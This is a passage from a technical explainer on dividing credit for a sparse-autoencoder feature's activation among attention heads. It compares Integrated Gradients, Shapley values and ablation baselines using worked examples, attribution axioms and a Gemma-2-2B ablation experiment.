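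RevealCancel can also be described as a path integral, averaged over two paths. One path turns up all the supporting heads together before the suppressing ones, and the other does the reverse. *Serial cost sharing* uses another path, along which every input moves at the same speed and stops when it reaches its final value. In the example, the sum crosses zero when each head has moved by 1, so 1 unit of each head's contribution goes to offsetting the bias.

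| Paths | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | 4.8 | 2.4 | −3.2 |
| Equal speeds (serial cost sharing) | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Average of two paths (RevealCancel) | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Average of six paths (Shapley value) | 4.17 | 2.17 | −2.33 |

IG is also the limit of the Shapley value as we divide the heads into smaller and smaller slices. Suppose we divide each head's contribution into a thousand equal slices and add all the slices in a random order. At any moment, roughly the same fraction of every head will be present, so the path stays close to the straight line. The Shapley values of A's slices then add up to almost 4.8 instead of 4.17.

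Researchers are still proposing new paths. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds an input's components one after another, strongest first, and brings each in gradually because abrupt changes would make the integral harder to compute. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) follows causal paths whose direction it must estimate numerically, which adds a small error that the straight-line path doesn't have.

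### Arguments over the path

The best-known test case is the smaller of two numbers, min(x_1, x_2), with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. IG gives all the credit to x_1 because it is the smaller input at every point on the line. The Shapley value splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Shrikumar and colleagues consider IG's answer misleading, because the output would be 0 without x_2.

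This is another form of the disagreement about inactive features. The minimum equals x_1 − ReLU(x_1 − x_2), and with these inputs the ReLU is off. IG gives x_1 and x_2 zero credit for the ReLU term, so x_1 keeps all the credit for the minimum. The Shapley value credits x_1 with 0.5 for raising the ReLU's input and x_2 with −0.5 for lowering it. The x_1 term alone gives x_1 a credit of 1 and x_2 a credit of 0, so subtracting the ReLU credits leaves 0.5 each. Anyone who thinks a suppressing head deserves credit for keeping a feature off should therefore agree with Shrikumar and colleagues here.

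Ward and colleagues defend the straight line on different grounds. They trained an ensemble of decision trees on 600 points clustered along a diagonal, and both the Shapley value and the straight-line method gave the two inputs roughly equal credit. When they retrained the model with 200 more points scattered over the whole area, the Shapley value gave one input up to six times as much credit as the other, while the straight-line scores changed much less. The Shapley paths pass through corners with little data, where the model's output may be close to arbitrary.

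This objection is weak for a single feature with fixed contributions, because the threshold function is known exactly at every corner and the attribution doesn't rely on guessed values. It is more serious when each set of heads requires a new run of the model, because that run may put the model in a state that no real text would produce.

Ward and colleagues also observe that half a player makes no sense in a sports team, which favours the Shapley value when the inputs are all-or-nothing. Half of a head's output is a well-defined vector, but the model never produces it on the text in question. The model never removes a head either, so neither the Shapley value nor the path integral has a clear advantage in this respect.

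### When the path makes no difference

Ward and colleagues prove that the path doesn't matter if the function is a sum of separate functions of each input. A thresholded sum has this form if no path crosses the threshold. For a ReLU, the lowest sum that any path can reach is the bias plus all the negative contributions, and the highest is the bias plus all the positive ones, assuming that no contribution overshoots its final value or changes direction. If the lowest sum is zero or more, every path gives the heads the same credit as DFA. If the highest sum is zero or less, every path gives all the heads zero credit.

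In the running example, the first condition requires a bias of at least 4, and the second requires a bias of at most −9. The bias is −1, well inside the range where the path matters. With the JumpReLU, the sums have to stay on one side of θ instead, so the first condition requires a bias above 5.5.

IG and the Shapley value can also agree when individual paths give different credits. Ward and colleagues show that they match for functions whose only interactions are products of two inputs. For example, if two inputs move from 0 to 2 and 3, one at a time, the input that moves last gets all the credit for their product, 6. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives each input 3, as does IG's straight-line path.

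A thresholded sum has more complicated interactions, so IG and the Shapley value usually agree only by coincidence. For contributions of 5, 3 and 1, they agree at a bias of −4.5, the halfway point, where the Shapley values are proportional to the contributions. At a bias of −8, the Shapley value gives each head a third, while IG gives them 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11.

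## Which axioms does each method satisfy, and do they single one out?

In the running example, head A's share ranges from 4 to 6 depending on the method. One way to choose a method is to list the properties a fair division should have, called *axioms*, and check which ones each method satisfies. A *uniqueness theorem* states that only one method satisfies every axiom on a particular list. For attention heads, the axioms leave two main candidates, IG and the Shapley value, and each lacks a property that the other has.

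### The axioms, restated for heads

*Completeness* requires the heads' shares to add up to the activation minus its value with no heads. IG and the Shapley value satisfy it, but one-at-a-time removal doesn't. DFA satisfies it on active tokens if the bias counts as a player or is positive. On inactive tokens, DFA is generally not complete either way.

The *null player* axiom requires that a head get zero credit if it never changes the activation, whichever other heads are present. If the bias in the example were −20, no combination of heads could activate the feature, so all three would be null players. DFA would still give them 6, 3 and −4, which violates the axiom. DFA can't violate it on an active token, because removing a head with a non-zero contribution always changes the output of an active ReLU.

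*Symmetry* means that two heads with equal contributions get equal shares. It excludes rules that add the heads in one fixed order, such as A, B, C, and credit each with the change it makes. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, use such a rule to refute the original SHAP paper's claim that symmetry follows from the other axioms. Sarpong and Commey's survey still lists that claim as a theorem.

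*Linearity* requires that if a quantity is a weighted sum of several features' activations, a head's share of it is the same weighted sum of the head's shares of those activations. DFA violates this when some of the features are inactive. Suppose a second feature reverses every sign in the example, with contributions of −6, −3 and 4 and a bias of 1. Its pre-activation is −4, so it is off. The first activation minus the second always equals the first feature's pre-activation, to which A contributes 6. But DFA gives A 6 for the first feature and −6 for the second, a difference of 12.

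*Sensitivity* requires that if only one head differs from its baseline and the activation changes, that head gets a non-zero share. All four methods satisfy this, but gradient times contribution can violate it. For example, if the bias is 1 and the only contribution is −5 from head C, then C lowers the activation from 1 to 0, but the gradient is now zero, so C gets no credit.

*Affine scale invariance* means that the shares don't depend on the units or the zero point used to record a head's contribution. For example, we could subtract 5 from A's recorded contribution, which turns 6 into 1, and add 5 to the bias. A's absence would then be recorded as −5, and removal, IG and the Shapley value would give the same shares as before. DFA has no baseline, so A's share would drop to 1.

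*Monotonicity* requires that raising a head's contribution, with everything else fixed, never lowers its share. *Neutrality to splitting or merging* requires that splitting a head into several, or merging several into one, leaves their total share and every other head's share unchanged. *Proportionality* requires that the shares be proportional to the inputs when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero.

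| Axiom (for a ReLU) | DFA | One-at-a-time removal | IG | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | If active, with the bias as a player | No | Yes | Yes |
| Null player | If active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity | If all the features are active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitivity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Affine scale invariance | Units only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
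| Monotonicity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neutrality to splitting or merging | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Proportionality | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The next table gives the shares of A, B and C in the running example and in three variations. In the last column, two heads that contribute 3 each replace A, and the first number is their combined share.

| | C contributes −4 | C contributes −6 | C contributes −9 | C contributes −4, A split |
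|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFA | 6, 3, −4 | 6, 3, −6 | 6, 3, −9 | 6, 3, −4 |
| Removal | 4, 3, −4 | 2, 2, −6 | 0, 0, −8 | 6, 3, −4 |
| IG | 4.8, 2.4, −3.2 | 4, 2, −4 | 0, 0, 0 | 4.8, 2.4, −3.2 |
| Shapley value | 4.17, 2.17, −2.33 | 3.33, 1.83, −3.17 | 2.67, 1.17, −3.83 | 4.33, 2.17, −2.5 |
| Activation to divide | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

### A stronger suppressor with a smaller share

When C contributes −6, it lowers the activation from 8 to 2, and IG gives it −4. When C contributes −9, it lowers the activation from 8 to 0, but IG gives it 0, even though it now suppresses the feature more. C's Shapley value becomes more negative, as expected, going from −19/6 to −23/6.

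This happens because IG's common factor shrinks as C's contribution, c, becomes more negative. While the feature is active, C's share is c(8 + c)/(9 + c). The share reaches its lowest value, −4, at c = −6, then rises to −3.5 at −7 and 0 at −8, and stays there as c falls further. Because C's share is 0 whenever C turns the feature off, a researcher who used IG to find the tokens on which C suppresses the feature most would miss all of those tokens.

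The climb can also be abrupt. When C's contribution goes from −7.5 to −8, its share changes by 2.5, five times as much. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that this multiple can be arbitrarily large on networks with ReLUs. By contrast, a head's Shapley value with a ReLU never changes by more than its contribution does.

With a ReLU, IG fails monotonicity only for heads that suppress the feature. The ReLU's slope never decreases, so raising a head's positive contribution can't lower the common factor, and therefore can't lower the head's share. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) notes the equivalent result in economics, that the Aumann–Shapley method is monotone when each additional unit costs at least as much as the one before. Monotonicity is therefore no reason to prefer the Shapley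 value over IG when no head suppresses the feature.

With a JumpReLU, the problem can also affect supporting heads. Suppose θ is 1.5, the bias is 1, head A contributes 10 and another head contributes −9.2. The activation is 1.8, and IG, corrected for the jump, gives A a credit of 22.5. If A contributed 11 instead, the activation would rise to 2.8, but A's credit would fall to 17.1.

### Splitting one head into two

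An engineer could split head A into two heads, each with A's attention weights and half its output matrix, without changing what the model computes. But the two new heads would have a combined Shapley value of 4.33, compared with 4.17 for A, and C's value would move from −2.33 to −2.5. Under IG, the new heads' combined share would equal A's, and the other heads' shares would stay the same.

The effect can be much larger. When heads contribute 5, 3 and 1 and the bias is −8, the feature needs all three heads, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If we replace the largest head with five heads that contribute 1 each, the feature needs all seven heads, and each gets 1/7. The five replacements together get 0.71, more than twice the share of the head they replaced. If we also split the head that contributes 3 into three equal heads, there are nine equal heads with 1/9 each. Adding up the shares of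 the heads that came from each original head gives 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11, which are IG's shares.

Combining heads changes Shapley values too. If we treat A and B as a single head, its share is 6, while their separate shares add up to 6.33. Dividing credit in stages also changes the shares, as Sundararajan and Najmi show with a product of three inputs. The same happens with three heads that each contribute 1 and a bias of −2, where the feature activates only when all three are present. Each head gets 1/3 if we treat all three as players. If two are in one layer and the third is in another, and we divide the credit between layers first and then between heads, the shares become 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

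This matters because a head is a unit of the architecture, and designers choose the number of heads before training. Many heads have several unrelated roles, and several heads sometimes seem to share one, like the three behind the "Which" feature. If the true units are roles, a Shapley calculation over heads will sometimes treat two units as one player and sometimes one unit as several. IG gives the same totals at any level of detail. In the earlier split by source token, A's contribution of 6 consisted of 6.3 from one token and −0.3 from another. IG credits these with 5.04 and −0.24, which add up to A's credit of 4.8.

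A defender of the Shapley value could reply that the number of players should matter. Splitting A lets us remove half of its output, and the Shapley value takes the effect of that removal into account. Someone who wants to know what happens when whole heads are present or absent has good reason to treat heads as the players. Comparing Shapley values between models with different numbers of heads is harder to justify.

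Careless grouping can also give misleading results with other methods. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser whose cost per click doubled on both search pages and other websites. Because most of the new clicks came from the cheaper websites, the average cost per click fell from about 50 cents to 4 cents. An attribution based on the average would make prices appear to have reduced the advertiser's spending, while treating the two prices separately and adding the results would make them appear to have increased it.

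### Three axioms that no method can combine

IG lacks monotonicity and the Shapley value lacks neutrality. No better method could have both and still be complete.

To see why, suppose a method is complete and neutral. Merging all the other heads into one doesn't change A's share, so the share can depend only on A's contribution, the total contribution and the bias. Splitting A into six heads that contribute 1 each doesn't change its total share either, so A must get six times the share of a head that contributes 1. The same reasoning applies to B and C, so the shares are proportional to the contributions, and completeness fixes their size.

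Any complete and neutral method has to give C a credit of −4 when C contributes −6, because the contributions total 3 and the activation is 2. When C contributes −10, the contributions total −1 and the activation is 0, so C's credit has to be 0. C's credit rises as its contribution falls, so any such method fails monotonicity in the same way as IG. DFA avoids this conflict only because it is not complete.

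### What Shapley's uniqueness theorem proves

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proved that only one rule for dividing the value of every cooperative game satisfies completeness, symmetry, the null player axiom and linearity. Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof, which breaks a game into simple games in which a particular group earns something only if all its members are present. The running example breaks down as follows:

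| Heads that must all be present | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount added to the activation | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −4 | −2 | 2 |

The activation for any set of heads is the sum of the amounts for every group inside it. For A and C, this is 5 + 0 − 4 = 1. In each simple game, heads outside the group are null players and get nothing, while symmetry and completeness give the members equal shares. By linearity, A's credit is the sum of its shares, 5 + 1/2 − 4/2 + 2/3 = 25/6. This is its Shapley value and the only credit the axioms allow.

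IG seems to satisfy the same four axioms, yet it assigns 4.8 to A. This is possible because Shapley's theorem applies only to rules that use just the feature's activations for the eight sets of heads, and IG also uses the feature's behavior when heads are partly on.

We can construct a second quantity that matches the example feature on all eight sets but differs when heads are at partial strength. For each group in the table, we take a ReLU that reaches 1 only when every member is at full strength, such as ReLU(c_A/6 + c_B/3 − 1) for A and B. We then multiply each ReLU by its group's amount and add the results. IG's shares of this new quantity are exactly the Shapley values, 25/6, 13/6 and −14/6. With every head at half strength, the new quantity is 3.5, while the real feature's activation is 1.5. The two have the same Shapley values but different IG shares. Someone who thinks half-strength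 heads are irrelevant can rely on Shapley's theorem, but the theorem gives someone who thinks they matter no reason to reject IG.

Symmetry is also a stronger condition in Shapley's theorem than in the table of axioms. It applies to any two heads that change the activation by the same amount when added to any set of other heads, even if their contributions differ. In the example with contributions of 5, 3 and 1 and a bias of −8, it requires equal shares because the feature activates only when all three heads are present. IG violates this condition because it assigns shares of 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11.

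### The many Shapley values

The theorem is also limited because it specifies how to divide the credit once we know the activation for every set of heads, but not how to determine those activations. Sundararajan and Najmi list several ways of doing this in machine learning and argue that the differences between these methods' results end up "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless".

One common version averages the model's output over the data that match the input on the features considered present. The four axioms still hold for the resulting game, but they may not hold for the model. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example of a model that returns y² and ignores x. In their data, x is 5 only when y is 5, so knowing that either one is 5 reveals the output. Both inputs get a credit of 11.25, although x has no effect on the model's output. They also trained a linear model to predict the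 progression of diabetes. Seven of its ten inputs had no effect, but this method gave them non-zero credit.

The results would be stranger still for attention heads, because their contributions are continuous. Probably no other token in a dataset gets a contribution of exactly 6 from A, so A's contribution alone identifies the token and therefore its activation. The same is true of B and C. The first head in each order therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every head the same share. If the average activation is 0.4, A, B and C get 1.2 each, even though C suppresses the feature. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging over similar values instead of exact matches, but it is unclear how similar they should be.

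The version used here, which replaces an absent head with a fixed baseline, avoids these problems because a head that doesn't affect the feature gets zero credit. Sundararajan and Najmi call it *Baseline Shapley* and argue that it needs its own uniqueness theorem, since infinitely many methods for continuous inputs satisfy the usual versions of Shapley's four axioms. They claim that if affine scale invariance is also required, adding monotonicity leaves only Baseline Shapley and adding proportionality leaves only IG. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) also names monotonicity as the property that distinguishes Baseline Shapley.

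### Uniqueness claims for paths and their repair

In the earlier paper that introduced IG, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods together satisfy completeness, linearity, the null player axiom and *implementation invariance*, which requires equal attributions for networks that compute the same function. They also claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry, but acknowledged that averages over several paths, including the Shapley value, could satisfy all these axioms too.

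The first claim comes from the economics of cost sharing, and Lundstrom and colleagues found that it doesn't carry over to neural networks. Friedman's original 2004 theorem assumes that costs start at zero and never fall as demand rises, and that nobody's share is negative. Neural networks need not meet these conditions, since a head such as C can lower the output.

Without those assumptions, the axioms allow paths that overshoot. Suppose two heads contribute 3 each and the bias is −5, so the activation is 1. A path could first raise the first head's contribution to 5, which leaves the activation at 0. It could then raise the second's to 3, which brings the activation to 3, and lower the first's back to 3, which reduces the activation to 1. The first head gets −2 and the second gets 3. These shares sum to the activation, and the method is linear and gives nothing to null players, but it assigns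 negative credit to a head that only supports the feature. Lundstrom and colleagues use a path that doubles back in this way as their counterexample, since no average of paths without reversals can produce a negative share here.

They found the same flaw in Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness result for IG. That proof rewrites any attribution problem as the difference between two cost-sharing problems, but a method can satisfy the stated axioms and still give negative shares in those problems. Sundararajan and Najmi's proof for Baseline Shapley uses the same reduction, so it has the same gap.

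An axiom called *non-decreasing positivity* fixes this. If moving the inputs from the baseline towards their actual values never lowers the output, no input may get a negative share. For heads with a ReLU, this means no head gets negative credit when there are no suppressors. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that the methods satisfying completeness, linearity, the null player axiom and non-decreasing positivity are exactly the weighted averages of attributions along paths that never reverse direction. IG and the Shapley value belong to this family.

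The claim that symmetry singles out IG was also wrong. Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021 that the axiom only applies to inputs with equal values, so a path can leave the straight line when the values differ. Serial cost sharing, which moves every head at the same speed, treats equal heads equally but gives different shares from IG.

Serial cost sharing violates affine scale invariance. If we recorded B's contribution in units half as large, it would be 6 instead of 3, and B would take twice as long to reach full strength. The shares would change from 5, 2 and −3 to 4, 2 and −2. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that IG is the only method based on a single path without reversals that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

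This theorem is less decisive for heads than it looks. Sun and Sundararajan find scale invariance especially compelling when the inputs measure different kinds of things, such as clicks and prices, but every head's contribution is already in units of the same pre-activation. The theorem also considers only single paths, so it excludes the Shapley value by assumption. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn make this restriction because a single path takes the least computation, but computation matters little for one threshold with a dozen heads.

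Their other characterizations don't assume a single path:

- One replaces the null player axiom with proportionality and affine scale invariance, and keeps completeness, linearity and non-decreasing positivity.
- Another combines completeness, linearity and the null player axiom with *symmetric monotonicity*. This compares credit per unit of input. If the output is always at least as steep in one input as in another, the first should get at least as much credit per unit.
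- The last starts from products of powers. If the output is x_1¹⁰⁰ × x_2 and the baseline is zero, the Shapley value gives each input half the credit, while IG gives x_1 100/101 of it because x_1 appears 100 times in the product. The theorem then extends this rule to other smooth functions by approximating them with polynomials.

Despite its name, symmetric monotonicity is compatible with IG's failure on C, because it compares slopes, not the sizes of contributions. With a single threshold, the output has the same slope with respect to every head, so all heads must get the same credit per unit. The Shapley value violates this axiom in the running example, where it gives A, B and C 0.69, 0.72 and 0.58 per unit.

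For a single feature, symmetric monotonicity and proportionality each directly require credit to be shared in proportion to contributions. Adding completeness gives IG's formula whenever the contributions don't total zero, so the other axioms aren't needed to determine the shares. These theorems therefore don't provide an independent argument that credit should be proportional.

The best argument for proportionality is Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's analogy with investment. If a return depends only on the total number of dollars invested, each investor should get a share in proportion to their stake. Heads that support a feature resemble these investors, since a unit of contribution has the same effect whichever head it comes from. The analogy is much weaker for heads that suppress the feature, because investors don't normally put in negative dollars that eliminate everyone else's return. Lundstrom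 and Razaviyayn also think there is probably no single best attribution method.

Sun and Sundararajan show that if a function is a sum of separate functions of each input and products in which no input appears more than once, IG and the Shapley value always agree, and a short list of basic axioms allows no other method. They also show that for any other function, the two methods disagree on at least some inputs, although both satisfy those axioms. A ReLU applied to the sum of several heads is one of these other functions, so the axioms don't single out one method for it.

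### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves more generally that, for moderately rich classes of models such as neural networks, any complete and linear attribution method can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The paper names IG and SHAP as examples. The theorem concerns how little these methods' scores may reveal. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but IG and the Shapley value satisfy both completeness and linearity.

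The problem arises even with a single input. The functions x and x(3 − x) both equal 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 2, so for a change from 0 to 2, any complete method that credits only x gives it 2 in both cases. But at x = 2, a small further increase in x raises the first function and lowers the second, so a researcher who knew only the score could not tell which would happen.

The theorem in this form doesn't apply to one feature with fixed contributions, because we already know the function. If the activation is above zero, a small increase in any head's contribution raises the activation by the same amount. If the pre-activation is below zero, a small enough increase leaves the activation at zero. The contributions and the bias also determine the exact activation after any set of heads is removed.

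Publishing only the IG shares leaves out the contributions and the bias, which are needed to predict the effect of removing B. In the running example, IG gives shares of 4.8, 2.4 and −3.2. It would give the same shares if these numbers were the contributions and the bias were zero. The activation is 4 in both cases, but removing B lowers it by 3 in the running example and by only 2.4 in the other.

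The theorem is more relevant when the inputs are heads in early layers and the function includes everything between them and the feature. That function can be almost anything, so neither completeness nor linearity guarantees that a head with a large score matters in the way a researcher expects. The paper recommends deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model and testing it directly by running the model repeatedly, which can work better than a more complex attribution method.

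## What should stand in for an absent head?

One-at-a-time removal, IG and the Shapley value all compare a feature's activation with what it would be if heads were absent. So far, we have treated an absent head as contributing zero. Researchers often substitute the head's average output instead, and this can matter more than the choice between IG and the Shapley value. In the running example, the substitution can change head A's credit from the largest to the smallest.

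### Four kinds of baseline

A *zero baseline* removes everything a head writes, so it suits a researcher who wants to know what the head's whole output does.

A *mean baseline* replaces a head's output with its average over a dataset. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes a head's output as an average plus a deviation from it. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation, so it isolates what the head did differently on this token. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts this as an advantage, because whatever a head does on every prompt, such as generic grammar processing, stays in place while the researcher studies one task.

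A *resampled baseline* replaces the head's output with its output on another input, chosen at random. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) prefers it because zeros and averages may both be far from anything the model produces. For attribution, Ward and colleagues describe computing the credits against many reference points and averaging the results. With a threshold, this can differ from computing the credits once against the average output. Suppose head A contributed 10 and 0 on two other tokens. Substituting these values in the running example gives activations of 8 and 0, which average 4, the same as the original activation. Substituting the mean contribution, 5, gives an activation of 3.

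A *counterfactual-prompt baseline* uses a second prompt that differs in one chosen respect, and credits the heads that account for the difference. Arora and colleagues pair "The parents" with "The parent", which changes the correct verb from "are" to "is". But Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that someone has to design such pairs for each task, which may be impossible for more general behaviours. When Arora and colleagues had no pairs, they used a zero baseline for attribution but tested the resulting circuits mainly with mean ablation, so a component could be selected under one baseline and tested under another.

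### Moving the starting point

Let m_i be the amount that head i's stand-in contributes to the pre-activation. Adding and subtracting these amounts gives

z = (b + m_1 + … + m_n) + (c_1 − m_1) + … + (c_n − m_n)

The pre-activation is the same as before, but the first bracket now serves as the bias, and each head's contribution is its deviation from the baseline. The earlier formulas for removal, IG and the Shapley value still work with these new numbers, but the sum starts at a different point relative to the threshold.

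Suppose the average contributions of A, B and C are 5, 0 and −1. The baseline pre-activation is then −1 + 5 + 0 − 1 = 3, and the deviations are 1, 3 and −3. With absent heads at their averages, the eight sets of heads give these sums:

| Heads at their actual values | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, with the bias | 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

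None of the sums is below zero, so the ReLU returns all of them unchanged. As a result, IG, the Shapley value and one-at-a-time removal all give credits of 1, 3 and −3. Head A gets credit for only 1 because it contributes 6 here and usually contributes 5.

These credits add up to 1, which is the activation of 4 minus the 3 that the feature would have with every head at its average. No head gets credit for those 3 units, which are most of the activation, so this method may not satisfy someone who wants to know why the feature is active at all.

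Whether the methods agree also depends on the averages. If A's average were 4 instead of 5, the sum would start at 2, and C alone would take it to −1. IG would give 2, 3 and −3, while the Shapley values would be about 1.83, 2.83 and −2.67.

### Which tokens to average over

For an SAE that reads the heads' outputs directly, using a mean baseline makes the feature's baseline pre-activation equal to its average pre-activation over the dataset. A feature that rarely fires will usually have a negative average on ordinary text. An average of 3 is more likely if the researcher chose texts on which the feature often fires. The choice of dataset can therefore determine whether the threshold matters.

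| Baseline contributions of A, B, C | Starting sum | IG | Shapley value | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero: 0, 0, 0 | −1 | 4.8, 2.4, −3.2 | 4.17, 2.17, −2.33 | 4 |
| Mean over texts where the feature often fires: 5, 0, −1 | 3 | 1, 3, −3 | 1, 3, −3 | 1 |
| Mean over ordinary text: 2, 1, −3 | −1 | 3.2, 1.6, −0.8 | 3.33, 1.33, −0.67 | 4 |
| Counterfactual prompt: 6, −1, −4 | 0 | 0, 4, 0 | 0, 4, 0 | 4 |

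The baseline figures are made up, but the activation is the same in every row. In the last row only head B behaves differently on the two prompts, so it gets all the credit.

A mean baseline can also reveal suppression that a zero baseline hides. In the inactive variant, where C contributes −9, IG with a zero baseline gives every head 0. If the heads' averages are 5, 0 and −1, IG's straight-line path starts at 3, where the feature is active, and crosses the threshold on its way to −1. IG then gives 0.75, 2.25 and −6, and the Shapley values are 0.5, 1.5 and −5. Both sets sum to −3, the change in the feature's activation from the baseline. IG still fails monotonicity, because if C contributed −21, its share would shrink from −6 to −3.75.

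The benefit is clearest in the earlier example, where C alone switches the feature on and off but gets no credit from DFA on the active tokens. C contributes −9 on half the tokens and 0 on the rest, so its average is −4.5. With a mean baseline, C gets a credit of 4.5 on the active tokens and −3.5 on the inactive ones, while A and B, which never vary, get 0.

Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* that a neutral baseline should put a classifier exactly on its decision boundary. For a feature, this would mean starting the sum at the threshold. Many combinations of inputs put a classifier on the boundary, so they set every input to the same percentile of its own distribution, reversing the scale for inputs that lower the output. In their tests on small classifiers, including one that predicted credit card defaults, this was the only baseline for which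 the model's confidence fell steadily to zero as they removed inputs. For heads, this baseline would measure how each one moved the feature away from the threshold, but the sum for some sets of heads could still fall below the threshold.

### A circuit that disappeared

An experiment from May 2026 shows how much the baseline can matter on a real feature. An independent researcher trained a TopK SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B. The researcher then ran 2,000 artificial sequences in which a pair of tokens, A B, appeared after a random prefix and A came up again after a short gap. One feature stood out as responding to this repetition. To find the head behind it, the researcher ablated the layer's heads one at a time and measured the change in the feature's activation:

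| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | About 0% | +14% |

Before trying mean ablation, the researcher had drafted an account in which head 3 drives the feature. Replacing any one head's output with its average changed the feature's activation by at most about 14%, and replacing head 3's no longer lowered it.

The two methods did give similar results for a second feature, which seemed to respond to parallel or repeated phrasing. Ablating head 6 lowered its activation by about 30% with either method.

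The researcher blamed the disagreement on zero being outside the model's normal range, but a simpler possibility is that the averages came from the same kind of sequences on which the researcher measured the effect. If head 3 adds roughly the same large amount to the feature on every repeated sequence, its average contains that amount too, and mean ablation leaves it in place. More generally, deviations from an average cancel out over the data that produced it, so mean ablation can't change a feature's average activation through the head's direct contribution as long as the feature stays above its threshold. The study used the same average vector for a head at every position, so the cancellation may not have been exact.

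The result for head 3 therefore suggests only that the feature's average level on these sequences doesn't depend on how the head's output varies between them. The head may still be important to the feature. Replacing its output with an average from sequences without repetition would better test whether it helps the feature detect repetition.

The 30% drop in the second feature is harder to dismiss because it remains after this cancellation. A threshold can produce such a drop. If a head contributes 10 on half the tokens and 0 on the rest, and everything else adds up to −2 on every token, a ReLU gives an average activation of 4. Mean ablation lowers this to 3, a 25% drop.

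These percentages also include indirect effects. The SAE reads the residual stream after layer 12's MLP, so ablating a head also changes the MLP's input and output. Under TopK, ablation can also change whether a feature stays active by changing other features' pre-activations. Either effect could explain why some activations rose.

The researcher listed several other limits. The experiment covered one model, one layer and one SAE size, used artificial text, and did not include resampling. Retraining the SAE with two other random seeds gave the same qualitative finding, but the effect sizes came from one run. The small effects under mean ablation could also mean that many heads each contribute a little, or that other heads can take over when one is missing.

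### How far ablation methods disagree

Li and Janson compared ablation methods on a larger set of components, but measured the model's predictions instead of a feature's activation. They describe two ways replacing a component can do damage. *Deletion* removes information the model needed, and *spoofing* inserts misleading information. Suppose a model relies on one component to distinguish two equally likely inputs. Without that information, it should give each answer a probability of 50%. If it receives the component's output from the other input, it will give the wrong answer a probability of 100%.

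To reduce spoofing, they propose *optimal ablation*, which replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average. If the rest of the model were linear and we measured damage by squared error, the best constant would be the mean. With a threshold, it can be a different value. In the example above, where a head contributes 10 or 0 and everything else adds up to −2, the activation is 8 or 0. The best constant is 6, which gives an activation of 4 on every token and an average squared error of 16. The mean gives an error of 17, while zero and resampling both give 32.

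The researchers tested all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They measured how far each ablation moved the model's predictions from the original ones, and how closely its ranking of components matched the ranking from counterfactual prompts:

| Ablation | Average damage | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
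|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.058 | 0.59 |
| Resampled | 0.056 | 0.83 |
| Mean | 0.041 | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual prompt | 0.030 | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.91 |

For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute the other methods' extra damage to spoofing, since the constant used in optimal ablation carries no information about the particular input. Zero ablation, resampling and mean ablation differ much less from one another in average damage, but zero ablation ranks the components quite differently from the other two.

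Optimal ablation is less convenient for dividing credit because the best constants depend on which components are absent together. Li and Janson note that Shapley values can be combined with any ablation method, including theirs, but doing this strictly would need a new optimisation for every set of heads.

### Is zero a neutral value?

Critics of zero ablation make two arguments. One is that it takes the model outside its normal range. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, notes that a head's output is never exactly zero during training, so some of the measured effect may be a reaction to the strange input. The other is that zero ablation is too aggressive. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that it required keeping more components to preserve the model's performance.

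The other argument is that a head may mainly add a constant. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) cites the researcher Neel Nanda's example of a head that always adds 100. Removing it could ruin the model's performance even though its output carries no information about the input. The paper mean-ablated the first layer of its own small model, and the error rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, which suggested that the layer did little more than add a constant.

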